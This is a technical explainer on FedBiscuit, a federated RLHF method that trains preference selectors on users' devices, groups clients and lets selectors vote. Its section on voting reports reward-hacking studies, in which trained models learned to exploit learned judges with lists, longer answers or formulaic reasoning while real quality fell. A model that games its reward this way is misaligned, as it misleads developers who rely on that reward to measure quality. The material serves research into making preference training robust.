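# FedBiscuit: learning from users' preferences without collecting their preference data

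## Training a preference selector without collecting preference data

FedBiscuit fits a language model to its users' preferences while the record of those preferences stays on the users' own devices. Wu, Liu and three colleagues, all then at Purdue University, proposed it in July 2024 in *On the Client Preference of LLM Fine-tuning in Federated Learning*. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version of that paper, with Lu Su as a sixth author, that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR. It keeps the algorithm but replaces most of the experiments, adding smaller models and comparisons with other federated methods. The earlier claim that FedBiscuit surpasses training on pooled data is no longer in the abstract.

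The method is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of steering a language model towards answers that people like. RLHF starts from preference data, which consists of prompts with two responses each and a record of which response a person preferred. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then use its predictions to fine-tune the language model. The choices normally come from hired labellers or, in their place, ChatGPT. Wu and colleagues argue that neither may share the tastes of the people who end up using the model, and that most users would refuse to hand over their own choices. They do not measure how many would refuse, but the worry is understandable when the prompts are private conversations.

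Federated learning trains a model without requiring users to hand over their data. A server sends a model to a number of clients (users or devices that hold data), and each client trains it on its own data and sends back only the changed model. In the standard algorithm, FedAvg, the server averages the returned models and starts another round. Language models are large to send back and forth, so Wu and colleagues train LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a frozen model. An adapter represents the update to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. With the rank of 8 they use, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix needs about 33,000 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million.

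### A judge that reads both answers

The clients train a binary selector, a language model that takes a prompt and two responses as a single input and outputs "A" if the first response is better or "B" if the second is. The input begins with an instruction to choose the more precise and concise summary or, for question answering, a helpful response that is "precise, concise, and casual". The developers wrote these criteria, not the clients. Training can override them, but a selector that has seen few choices will still rely on the developers' idea of a good answer.

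A reward model, the usual judge in RLHF, works differently. It reads one response y to a prompt x and returns a score r(x, y). Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, built on FedBiscuit's code but had clients train a reward model, so federated training does not itself require a selector. Their loss for a pair is the standard one:

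−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the response the person preferred, y⁻ is the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the score of y⁺ rises relative to the score of y⁻.

Wu and colleagues chose the selector to save computation. Training a network requires keeping the intermediate values of the forward pass (the computation graph) until the backward pass has used them. The reward model's loss contains two scores, so a client must hold two graphs per pair, while the selector needs one. But the selector's single input is longer, so the size of the saving depends on the task. For a 400-token forum post with two 50-token summaries, a reward model processes two inputs of 450 tokens, 900 in all, while the selector processes one of 500, not counting the instruction. For a 50-token question with two 300-token answers, the totals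 are 700 and 650. Because the computation for attention grows with the square of the input length, the selector may well need more computation than the reward model in this second case.

FedBis also enters every recorded choice twice, once in each order, which brings the forum post to 1,000 tokens per choice. The remaining advantage is lower peak memory, since the two entries need not be in the same batch, and this could matter a good deal on a weak device. Neither version of the paper reports memory use or training time for the two designs, so the saving remains theoretical. The case for it is stronger when prompts are long and responses are short than when the reverse is true.

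### FedBis step by step

FedBis, the simpler method that FedBiscuit builds on, trains one selector across all clients. FedBiscuit trains several, each with its own group of clients, and has them vote.

Each client adds each of its recorded choices to its training set twice, once with the preferred response first and "A" as the correct output, and once with the responses swapped and "B" as the correct output. The client then trains the selector as a classifier with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the selector gives to the correct letter. If this probability for one pair is 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the losses are 0.22 and 0.51, with a mean of about 0.37. A selector that had learned nothing and gave each letter a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69.

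Training proceeds in communication rounds. In the ICLR experiments on summarization, the server randomly picked 5 of 53 clients in each of 500 rounds and sent them the current selector. Each client trained it for 30 steps on batches of 32 entries and sent it back, and the server combined the returned selectors. For question answering, the server picked 10 of 200 clients per round. The clients were simulated using slices of public datasets.

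The rule for combining selectors has a small oddity. If there are M clients, A of them take part, and client m has weight pₘ in the overall objective, the new selector is

φ = (M/A) · Σ pₘ φₘ

with the sum running over the clients that took part. When all weights are equal this is a plain average. When they are not, the multipliers add up to one only on average over many rounds, and in a single round the rule can inflate or shrink the whole model. The factor M/A is there so that the expected result equals the weighted average over all clients. As for what the server learns along the way, it receives no text, but the authors grant that it might infer a client's preferences from the returned selector, and they suggest cryptographic aggregation as a remedy.

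The clients take no part in the remaining steps. The server holds a set of prompts without labels (42,782 forum posts in the ICLR summarization task) and has the language model write n responses to each. This gives n(n−1)/2 pairs per prompt, or six pairs for four responses. The selector labels each pair with whichever letter has the higher probability. A probability of 0.51 produces the same label as 0.99, so the labels don't show which pairs were nearly tied. Wu and colleagues list the neglect of responses of similar quality among their limitations.

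The last step trains the language model on these labels. The traditional algorithm for this, proximal policy optimization, needs a score for each response, which a selector cannot supply. The authors therefore use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and found to do as well as the older methods or better, with almost no tuning. Its loss for one labelled pair is

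−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the language model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training began. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely a response has become. The loss falls when the preferred response gains on the other one, relative to where both started.

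The number β sets how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to lower the loss. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other. With β at 0.1, the loss drops only to 0.63, so training still pushes the model strongly to move further. With β at 1, the loss drops to 0.22, and the model can stay close to the frozen copy.

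The formula comes from the reward model's loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts the derivation with a reward r and the model that earns the most of it without straying far from π₀. The probability this model gives a response is π₀(y|x) multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and π₀'s, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses share the same prompt, so that term cancels when their rewards are subtracted. The language model's own probability ratios can therefore serve as scores, and no separate reward model is necessary.

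### What entering both orders achieves

Wu and colleagues write in the first version that a dataset with every pair in both orders "eliminates the position effects". It does balance the data. A selector that always answers "A" is right exactly half the time, so a habit of favouring the first place earns nothing by itself. Consistent answers are another matter. They would require that the probability of "A" for two responses equal the probability of "B" once the responses change places, and nothing in the selector's construction ties those two numbers together. (A reward model has the property for free: swapping the responses only flips the sign of the difference in scores.)

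Training on both orders penalizes a position effect, but the penalty is gradual, so a selector can finish training with some of the effect left, particularly on responses unlike those it trained on. The selector with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 picks the better response in both orders, and its mean loss is 0.37. A selector that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9 when the better response comes first and 0.4 when it comes second answers "A" both times. Its mean loss is 0.51, still well below the 0.69 of a coin toss. Averaged over the two orders, both selectors have the same log-odds in favour of the better response, so they differ only in how much position affects them. With no position effect, both would give the correct letter a probability of 0.71 in either order, for a loss of 0.34.

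Other work with pairwise judges is worded more carefully. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes randomizing the order of the replies in training as a way to alleviate positional bias. Sometimes this has little effect. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a judge trained on replies in random order still learned to favour the first. An earlier version of that work always put the better reply first when testing the judge, and reported an accuracy of up to 95.2%. Swapping the replies reduced accuracy to 19.2%. With the replies in random order during testing, accuracy at the point in training that seemed best would have been 57.1%.

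The effect also appears in existing judges trained by other groups. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) changed the order of responses shown to several of them, and RRM-7B's score on one test varied between 75.8 and 29.6. The paper's own judge stayed stable. The paper had randomized the order while collecting that judge's reward signals, so such measures may still be useful. Neither experiment used FedBis's exact method, which shows every pair in both orders instead of one random order. The effect is therefore worth measuring in FedBis, but these experiments don't establish its size there.

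A selector's bias toward the first response matters because the server presents each pair of generated responses in one order only, so a choice that would change if the order were reversed goes straight into the training data. But all n responses to a prompt are random draws from the same language model, and their order is arbitrary, so this bias cannot favour, for example, long or polite answers. It produces wrong labels at random, mostly on close pairs. The obvious fix would be to query both orders and average the log-odds. This would double the labelling computation, which the server can presumably handle.

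### Preferences that go in a circle

A selector can also give answers that no set of scores could produce. For example, it can prefer response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 3 to response 1. A reward model cannot produce this cycle because the score of response 1 would have to be higher than itself. The selector judges each pair as a separate input, so nothing prevents such a cycle. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* therefore calls a model that reads both responses a "more expressive" version of one that scores them one at a time.

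Some circles are errors, but others arise when people who are each consistent disagree with one another. Suppose one client ranks three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two of the three clients prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. A selector trained to the optimum on their choices would give each of these preferences a probability of two thirds, which accurately describes the group.

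The language model cannot use the selector's extra expressiveness, because DPO gives each response a single score, β times the log ratio, and so brings back the restriction that the selector avoids. If the selector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the sum of the three losses is lowest when all three scores are equal, which means that training leaves the relative odds of the responses unchanged. This is probably harmless, but it means that the case for a selector over a reward model in FedBis has to rest on computation.

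### When clients train the language model itself

Other federated methods don't use a separate judge. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye et al., 2024), a framework for training language models on decentralized data, includes FedDPO, in which each client applies the DPO loss to its own copy of the language model and the server averages the copies. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan et al., 2025) moves the whole reinforcement learning loop to the client. The client's copy acts, the user gives feedback, the client adds that feedback to its reward function and improves its copy by several steps, and the server averages the changes. This lets users adapt their own copies to their tastes, whereas FedBis produces a single language model for everybody. But a FedRLHF client has to run the model and collect new feedback during training, while a FedBis client needs only choices its user has already made.

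In the ICLR version, Wu and colleagues also argue that FedBis gives the language model better training data. FedDPO trains the model on the clients' stored responses, which may differ greatly from its own output, whereas FedBis uses pairs of responses the model has just generated. They offer this as a plausible explanation for FedDPO's weaker results, but none of their experiments isolates the effect. FedBis also moves the mismatch to the selector, which learns from the clients' stored responses but must then judge the language model's. FedRLHF avoids the mismatch because its feedback concerns the current model's own behaviour.

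The clearest practical difference is what a client has to run. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the two-stage design for a personalized variant, presents it as an answer to clients' limited computing power. In the first version of FedBiscuit that advantage was small, because the selector and the language model were both built on 7-billion-parameter models. The ICLR version also reports selectors trained from a half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model and used to label data for a language model fourteen times as large. Under FedDPO, the owner would have had to send out the larger model, and clients would have had to train it.

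## Grouping clients whose preferences are alike

FedBis trains one selector for all clients, which works badly if the clients differ a lot. Wu and colleagues call these differences preference heterogeneity. The term covers clients who ask about different subjects and clients who prefer opposite answers to the same question. These two kinds of difference cause different problems for averaging.

Clients can ask about different subjects without having conflicting preferences. If one client asks about recipes and another about tax, a single selector could in principle learn to judge both. The problem arises from averaging copies that have each trained for a while on one subject. In a toy example, the selector has a single weight w, and the loss is 9(w − 1)² for the recipe client and w² for the tax client. The total loss is lowest at w = 0.9. But if each client trains until its own loss stops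 falling, the recipe client returns w = 1 and the tax client returns w = 0, so the average is 0.5. Further rounds give the same result. If each client took only one small step per round, the average would gradually approach 0.9. FedBis, with 30 steps per round, lies somewhere between these extremes, and Wu and colleagues expect the main drawback to be slower training.

Opposite preferences are a harder problem. Suppose 70% of clients prefer the short answer to a question and 30% prefer the long one. The selector's input doesn't show whose choice it is predicting, so the best it can do is give the short answer a probability of 0.7. Its loss is then 0.61, not far below the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer a probability of 0.5. However long it trains, its label will be wrong for the 30% who prefer the long answer. If the clients split evenly, the label may depend on which of them the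 server sampled last.

Grouping clients with similar preferences removes the contradiction, because each group can have a selector that fits its members. The case for grouping is weaker when clients differ in subject. A selector for each subject learns from less data, and in FedBiscuit every selector later votes on every prompt, so a selector trained on recipes also judges answers about tax. This matters when interpreting the paper's results, because the clients in its question-answering task differ mostly in subject. Wu and colleagues divided Reddit questions unevenly by domain and used likes to determine which answers were preferred, so any difference in taste between two clients is a difference between forums.

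### From warm-up to balanced groups

FedBiscuit trains U selectors, φ₁ to φ_U, and counts each client's loss only under the selector that suits it best. The aim is to minimize

Σ pₘ · minᵤ Fₘ(φᵤ)

where the sum runs over all clients, pₘ is the weight of client m, and Fₘ(φᵤ) is the average loss of selector u on that client's choices. With one selector this is the objective of FedBis. A constraint requires the largest and smallest groups to differ by at most one client. Strictly speaking, the formula and the constraint don't fit together. A client that the constraint moves out of its best group trains another selector, but the formula still counts its loss under the best one.

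Wu and colleagues want groups of equal size because a selector with few clients may overfit to them, and one with no clients would remain untrained. Each selector also has one vote when the server labels data, so with unequal groups a handful of clients could have as much influence as all the others.

Training begins with a warm-up. Each client first sets aside a small part of its choices as validation data. The server then trains the selectors one after another, each for 50 rounds on randomly sampled clients, as in FedBis. The selectors all start from the same pretrained model and differ mainly because the server samples different clients for each. These differences are probably small, because with 10 of 200 clients sampled per round, about 92% of clients take part in each selector's warm-up at least once. With three selectors, the warm-up leaves 350 of the 500 rounds for training in groups,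 and with five it leaves 250.

Next, the server sends every selector to every client. Each client computes each selector's average loss on its own validation data and reports the U results to the server. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss (the greedy step) and then evens out the group sizes. In the rounds that follow, a sampled client receives and trains only its own group's selector. The server repeats the grouping every τ rounds (50 for summarization, 100 for question answering). An accidental difference between selectors can grow because the clients that a selector happens to suit slightly better then train it further toward their own preferences.

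Suppose six clients report these losses for three selectors:

| Client | Selector 1 | Selector 2 | Selector 3 | Greedy choice | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 3 | 3 |

The greedy step produces groups of 4, 1 and 1. Equal groups would have two clients each, so two clients must leave selector 1. Wu and colleagues don't specify which ones. In Kim and colleagues' implementation, the server moves whichever client's loss rises least. Client 3's loss rises by 0.05 when it moves to selector 2, and client 4's rises by 0.06 when it moves to selector 3. The average loss over the six clients rises from 0.46 to 0.48.

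Balancing does little harm here because clients 3 and 4 were nearly indifferent. It can do more harm when the real groups are unequal. *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by the lead author of the study by Kim and colleagues, simulated 40 clients in real groups of 5, 15, 15 and 5. Four equal groups have ten places each, so neither group of 15 fits into one. At best, two selectors train on clients who all agree, and each of the other two trains on a small group plus five outsiders. In the experiment, the equal-size rule did worse than that, splitting one of the groups of five between selectors. But grouping without the rule also split one of the groups of 15, so the rule was not the only source of error.

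When each of the four real groups had ten clients and there were four selectors, the balanced version recovered the groups exactly. With three selectors it merged some groups, and with five it split one. An operator who doesn't know the number of real groups would have to guess it.

### How far a selector moves in a round

FedBiscuit cannot reuse the averaging rule of FedBis, which assumes that every sampled client has trained the same selector. If only 3 of 10 sampled clients belonged to a group, that rule would shrink their selector to 30% of its proper size. The replacement is

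φᵤ ← (1 − Σ pₘ) φᵤ + Σ pₘ φᵤ,ₘ

where both sums run over the sampled clients in group u, and φᵤ,ₘ is the selector as client m returns it. The multipliers now add up to one in every round. If the server samples nobody from a group, its selector stays as it was, and a single client can shift it only slightly.

The drawback is that each selector changes very slowly. With 200 equally weighted clients, each has a weight of 0.5%. If the server samples 10 of them and there are three groups, about 3.3 clients train each selector in an average round. The selector therefore moves about 1.7% of the way to its clients' models, whereas FedBis replaces the selector with the average of its clients' models. For summarization, with 5 of 53 clients sampled per round, the selector moves about 3.1% of the way under the same assumptions.

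At 1.7% of a full step per round, 350 rounds add up to about six full steps if the clients' updates keep pointing in the same direction. The warm-up contains 50 full steps, all taken with clients from the whole population. So under the printed rule, the warm-up may shape FedBiscuit's selectors much more than training within their groups does.

The experiments probably used the small steps, although a scaling factor in the code would change the calculation. The algorithm's inputs include a global learning rate, which would normally scale the server's step, but none of the printed rules uses it and the paper's hyperparameter lists give no value for it. Kim and colleagues, who built on the released code, also state the rule without it.

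Training can remain stable with a larger step. Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD, also groups clients by validation loss, but it averages all the models a group has returned since the last regrouping and moves the group's selector 60% of the way to that average. In their test with four unequal groups, it recovered every group exactly.

Regrouping also requires extra communication, since the server sends all U selectors to all M clients. Over R rounds, Wu and colleagues estimate this adds on the order of M·U·⌊R/τ⌋ selector transfers. In the question-answering task, the server regroups four times, which adds 2,400 downloads with three selectors. Ordinary training over 500 rounds takes 5,000 downloads and 5,000 uploads, so the total rises by about a quarter. LoRA adapters are small enough to make this manageable. Reaching every client at each regrouping is likely to be harder, particularly if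 the clients are phones. The number of transfers also grows with the total number of clients, whereas in ordinary training it depends only on how many clients the server samples. For example, one regrouping with a million clients and three selectors would send three million adapters.

### A test on clients who disagree

Wu and colleagues never compare their groups with random groups of the same size, so their results can't show what grouping clients by similar preferences contributes. Kim and colleagues (August 2026) come closer to showing this. They refer to reward models, but according to their appendix they reused FedBiscuit's selector and treated its two outputs as the scores of the two responses, so their findings apply fairly directly to selectors.

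The main test used synthetic clients with opposite preferences. GPT-4o-mini wrote two responses to each of 52,000 prompts. For half of the prompts, one response was at an elementary level and the other at PhD level. For the rest, one was humorous and the other was not. Each of the 40 clients belonged to one of four groups, one for each combination of preferences. In one version, each group had ten clients. In another, the two groups that preferred elementary answers had 15 clients each, and the two that preferred PhD-level answers had 5 each. A further test used 34 real annotators of Reddit summaries, whose groups, if any, were unknown.

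Their FedBiscuit keeps the warm-up, the balancing and the slow aggregation rule. It has four selectors, warms up each for 20 rounds instead of 50, and regroups the clients every 20 rounds. Each client, instead of using the vote, takes the selector with the lowest loss on its validation data and fine-tunes it on its own choices. This turns the group selectors into starting points for personal models, a use Wu and colleagues had not proposed. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that the models predicted correctly before and after this fine-tuning. All results come from a single random seed.

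| Starting model | Equal groups, before | After 10 steps | Unequal groups, before | After 10 steps | Real annotators, before | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One FedAvg model | 50.4 | 92.5 | 55.6 | 90.6 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| FedBiscuit | 68.8 | 66.9 | 78.5 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| FedGD | 49.2 | 94.6 | 55.0 | 92.4 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| One model, pooled data | 51.8 | 53.7 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.0 |
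| One model per true group, pooled data | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 91.7 | – | – |

The FedAvg model starts at chance and overtakes FedBiscuit within ten steps. Kim and colleagues explain that every client's copy must learn to detect which response is humorous to predict that client's choices, and the copies differ only in whether they favor that response. Averaging them strengthens the shared ability to detect humor and cancels much of the preference for or against it. In a shorter run with equal groups, the averaged model's scores for two responses differed by about 2.4 on average, compared with 12 to 23 for the models trained on true groups, so a few local steps were enough to reverse a wrong preference.

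The explanation fits the data, but the effect largely disappeared when the learning rate was ten times smaller. It also depended on the length of training. With unequal groups, ten local steps brought the FedAvg model to 90.6% after 400 rounds of federated training, but only 61.8% after 200. FedGD speeds this up by using its groups only to decide which clients to sample. It finds the groups in the first half of training, then discards their selectors and trains a single new model, drawing clients evenly from each group.

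These results are strong evidence against using group models as starting points for personal models. Even a model trained on a client's true group barely improved with fine-tuning, and after 80 steps it was at 91.6%, below FedAvg's 94.7%. The dissertation reports the same conclusion with and without balancing, so the equal-size rule doesn't explain the result.

They don't count against grouping without personalization, which is how FedBiscuit uses it. Before fine-tuning, FedBiscuit scored 18 points higher than the FedAvg model with equal groups and 23 points higher with unequal ones. With unequal groups, always choosing the elementary answer is right for three quarters of the clients, so a single fixed set of preferences can reach 62.5% overall, compared with 50% when the groups are equal. FedBiscuit's higher score with unequal groups therefore doesn't mean that it grouped those clients better.

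FedBiscuit's 68.8% is still far below the 92.1% of models trained on the true groups. The small steps are a more likely explanation than wrong grouping, since in the dissertation the balanced version found four equal groups without error. With 5 of 40 clients sampled per round and four groups, a selector moves only about 3% of the way to its clients' models. Running the same test with FedGD's larger steps would show whether FedBiscuit's groups are better than its selectors' results suggest.

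With the real annotators, grouping didn't help even before fine-tuning. FedBiscuit's fall from 59.1% to 57.1% may be chance, since each figure is based on 1,700 choices and has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Its final 5.9-point gap from FedAvg is harder to attribute to chance. Results also got slightly worse with more groups, from 58.9% with two to 57.5% with three and 57.1% with four. These annotators may not have had strongly opposed tastes, since they came from a labelling project in which, as Wu and colleagues note, labellers met from time to time to reach a consensus. The test is therefore weak evidence of how grouping would work among ordinary users, who don't hold such meetings.

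### One language model for every group

Koo and colleagues object that FedBiscuit produces a single language model, however many selectors it trains. They argue that such methods "implicitly enforce a consensus that does not exist". Their alternative, FedVPA-GP, infers a vector of 32 numbers from each client's choices and feeds it to both the selector and the language model, so the same weights can produce different answers for different clients.

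FedBiscuit and FedVPA-GP were tested on a public dataset of preference comparisons, some about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. Half of the clients held only helpfulness comparisons and half only harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers against those of the same model before training. With ten clients and Gemma-2B, FedBiscuit won 51.7% of the time on helpfulness and 82.5% on harmlessness, while FedVPA-GP won 73.2% and 96.3%. With 100 clients, FedBiscuit dropped to 43.4% and 76.1%, and FedVPA-GP to 60.2% and 92.5%. FedDPO, which has neither groups nor a vote, scored about the same as FedBiscuit throughout.

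The comparison puts FedBiscuit at a disadvantage. Training lasted 50 rounds, as many as Wu and colleagues use to warm up one selector. FedBiscuit had three selectors for two real groups, whereas FedVPA-GP's setting matched the true number of groups. Each evaluation used at most 30 samples, and a win rate from 30 samples has a standard error of up to 9 points. However, the gap appeared in every setting, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The clients' preferences were also less opposed than Koo and colleagues' term "conflicting" suggests. The two groups never labelled the same pair in opposite ways, and a single model could satisfy both by helping with ordinary requests and refusing dangerous ones.

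Another experiment shows more directly how a consensus model affects clients in the minority. It used ten clients and a half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, and varied how many clients held helpfulness data and how many held harmlessness data. When 80% held helpfulness data, FedBiscuit's win rate was 51.2% on helpfulness and 70.2% on harmlessness. When only 20% did, the rates were 44.2% and 78.2%. The model shifted towards the majority's preferences, even with grouping.

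The objection is therefore correct about the output, though Wu and colleagues set out to capture common preferences, not to serve each client separately. FedBiscuit's groups change little for clients in the minority, because the majority still decides the label. The server could skip the vote and train one language model adapter on each selector's labels, so that these clients benefit too. This would multiply the computation for labelling and DPO by the number of groups, but the server already knows which group each client belongs to.

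## Voting among selectors as a guard against reward hacking

Wu and colleagues intend the vote among selectors to guard against reward hacking as well as settle differences between groups. In reward hacking, training raises a model's score from a learned judge while the real quality of its answers stays the same or falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive and overly long answers among the symptoms. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observed reward hacking when they trained an assistant against reward models fitted to human choices. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data, but about half of the assistant's answers by the end of training.

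The argument for the vote is that a language model can learn to "cheat" a single selector, so that its answers win without getting better. Several selectors should be harder to cheat, because an answer that exploits a flaw in one still has to satisfy the others. Labels from a majority vote should therefore be safer to train on.

The last step is weaker than it looks because an answer needs only a majority of the selectors to win, whereas Wu and colleagues discuss how hard it is to satisfy all of them. With three selectors, an answer has to exploit only two, and when two of them disagree on the merits, exploiting a flaw in the third is enough.

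### How much a vote can add

For each pair of responses, every selector picks one, and the response with more votes is labeled as preferred. With U selectors, the winner needs at least (U + 1)/2 votes. U has to be odd to avoid ties, and the experiments use three or five. Each vote counts equally, however close the selector's decision was. If two selectors give response A a probability of 0.51 and the third gives it 0.01, A wins two votes to one, although averaging the log-odds would clearly favor the other response.

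Voting works well when the selectors' errors are independent. Suppose three selectors each pick the better response 70% of the time. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of pairs, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five selectors, this rises to 83.7%.

FedBiscuit's selectors are unlikely to make nearly independent errors, because they share a pretrained model and an instruction, and most clients take part in every selector's warm-up. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, where 1 would mean identical errors. Suppose the three selectors make the same choice on 37% of pairs and choose independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.37, and the vote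 is right 75.3% of the time. Voting adds 5.3 points, compared with 8.4 if the errors were fully independent.

Real votes have often improved accuracy less than votes among independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues also tested five judges from different developers, whose accuracy averaged 66%. The judges' majority vote reached 70.5%, while independent judges of that accuracy would have reached about 78%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. On the main dataset, the vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while a vote among independent judges was predicted to be right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

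More selectors can't remove an error they all share. For judges whose scores are averaged, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error as

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

where J is the number of judges, σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the average correlation between errors. With ρ at 0.37, three judges reduce the variance to 58% of its original value and five reduce it to 50%, but no number of judges can bring it below 37%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. Someone has to compare them with an outside measure of quality.

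The first version of FedBiscuit includes one direct measurement of the vote. Wu and colleagues found that the single FedBis selector agreed with human labels on 70.44% of summary pairs and FedBiscuit's vote on 70.52%. A vote among equally accurate selectors with independent errors would have reached at least 79%. Some of this shortfall is probably unavoidable, since people often disagree about which response is better in ways no selector can predict. FedBiscuit's individual selectors may also have been less accurate than the FedBis selector, in which case the vote made up for their weakness, but the paper doesn't give their separate scores.

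### Earlier ensembles of reward models

The idea of using several judges comes from two studies of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained five smaller ones to imitate it. In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the small models chose the best. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models, prevented reward hacking. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

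A majority vote is more like averaging the scores than taking the lowest one, because a response can win even if a selector votes against it. Coste and colleagues trained every reward model on all the data because models trained on less did worse, whereas FedBiscuit divides the clients among its selectors after the warm-up. This may make the selectors' errors less alike, but it gives each one less training data.

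Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models need to differ, using the same Reddit summarization data as FedBiscuit. When one reward model picked the best of several summaries, its pick beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models built on one pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five separately pretrained ones raised it to 90%. FedBiscuit's selectors share a pretrained model, so the two-point gain is the closer comparison, although training on different clients may add some variety. Even separate pretraining didn't stop the assistant from writing lists, or summaries from doubling in length, because all five reward models gave these changes higher scores.

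Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found a similar limit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using the average judgement of four language models as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, as it had with a single evaluator. The model had learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. Showing a single evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts helped more, and largely eliminated the collapse.

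FedBiscuit's use of separate LoRA adapters may help it resist reward hacking. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members shared everything but a final layer. However, going from three selectors to five may add little. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used three ensemble members because Coste and colleagues had found no gain from four or five with a fixed amount of computation.

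### Labels that never change

In the mathematics experiment, the evaluators scored new answers throughout training, so the model could learn by trial and error what raised its reward. The model in FedBiscuit cannot do this, because the selectors label the original model's responses once, before DPO, and do not judge its later responses.

Voting helps when one selector has a bias that the others lack, but a bias shared by most selectors still enters the labels, and the model can learn it. If the selectors tend to pick the longer response, DPO makes long responses more likely, and the labels don't indicate how long is too long. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier measurements of this kind of overoptimization in direct alignment algorithms, which include DPO. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty for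 moving away from the starting model weakens. In DPO, β sets that penalty.

The evidence for reward hacking in FedBis is a figure in the paper's first version, which shows how Auto-J, a language model trained to grade responses, rates the summaries that a selector picks from several candidates. For FedBis, the rating rises and then falls as selector training continues, while FedBiscuit's is still rising after 500 rounds. Wu and colleagues call the fall reward hacking, but the selector is more likely overfitting to the clients' choices and getting worse at judging new summaries. The language model that writes the candidates doesn't change during this test, so it cannot be learning to exploit the selector.

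FedBiscuit may peak later because its selectors haven't trained long enough to overfit, rather than because they vote. With three selectors and the ICLR version's summarization settings, each selector takes 50 full steps in the warm-up. Under the averaging rule as printed, it then takes the equivalent of about 11 more in the remaining 350 rounds, compared with a total of 500 for FedBis.

### A group that loses every vote

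Even perfectly accurate selectors can leave some clients without influence. Suppose two of three equal groups prefer short answers and the third prefers long ones. The short answer wins every vote. The third group's selector affects a label only when the other two disagree, so a third of the clients could take part in all the training without affecting answer length.

The response that wins the selectors' vote is not always the one most clients favour, though Wu and colleagues say it is. Suppose there are three equal groups of clients, each with its own selector. If 51% of the clients in each of two groups prefer response A, and everyone in the third prefers B, accurate selectors vote two to one for A, although only 34% of all clients prefer it. A single selector that accurately reflected the whole population would pick B.

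Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared other ways of combining groups' judgements. Each group was a country in an international opinion survey, and a local model scored how well the language model predicted that country's answers. The server trained Gemma-2-2B on the average, the lowest or the highest of these scores, or on an adaptive combination:

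log( (1/N) · Σ exp(α₉ r₉) )

N is the number of countries, r_g is the score from country g, and α_g is larger for countries that the model has served badly so far. When the scores are nearly equal, the adaptive rule uses the plain average.

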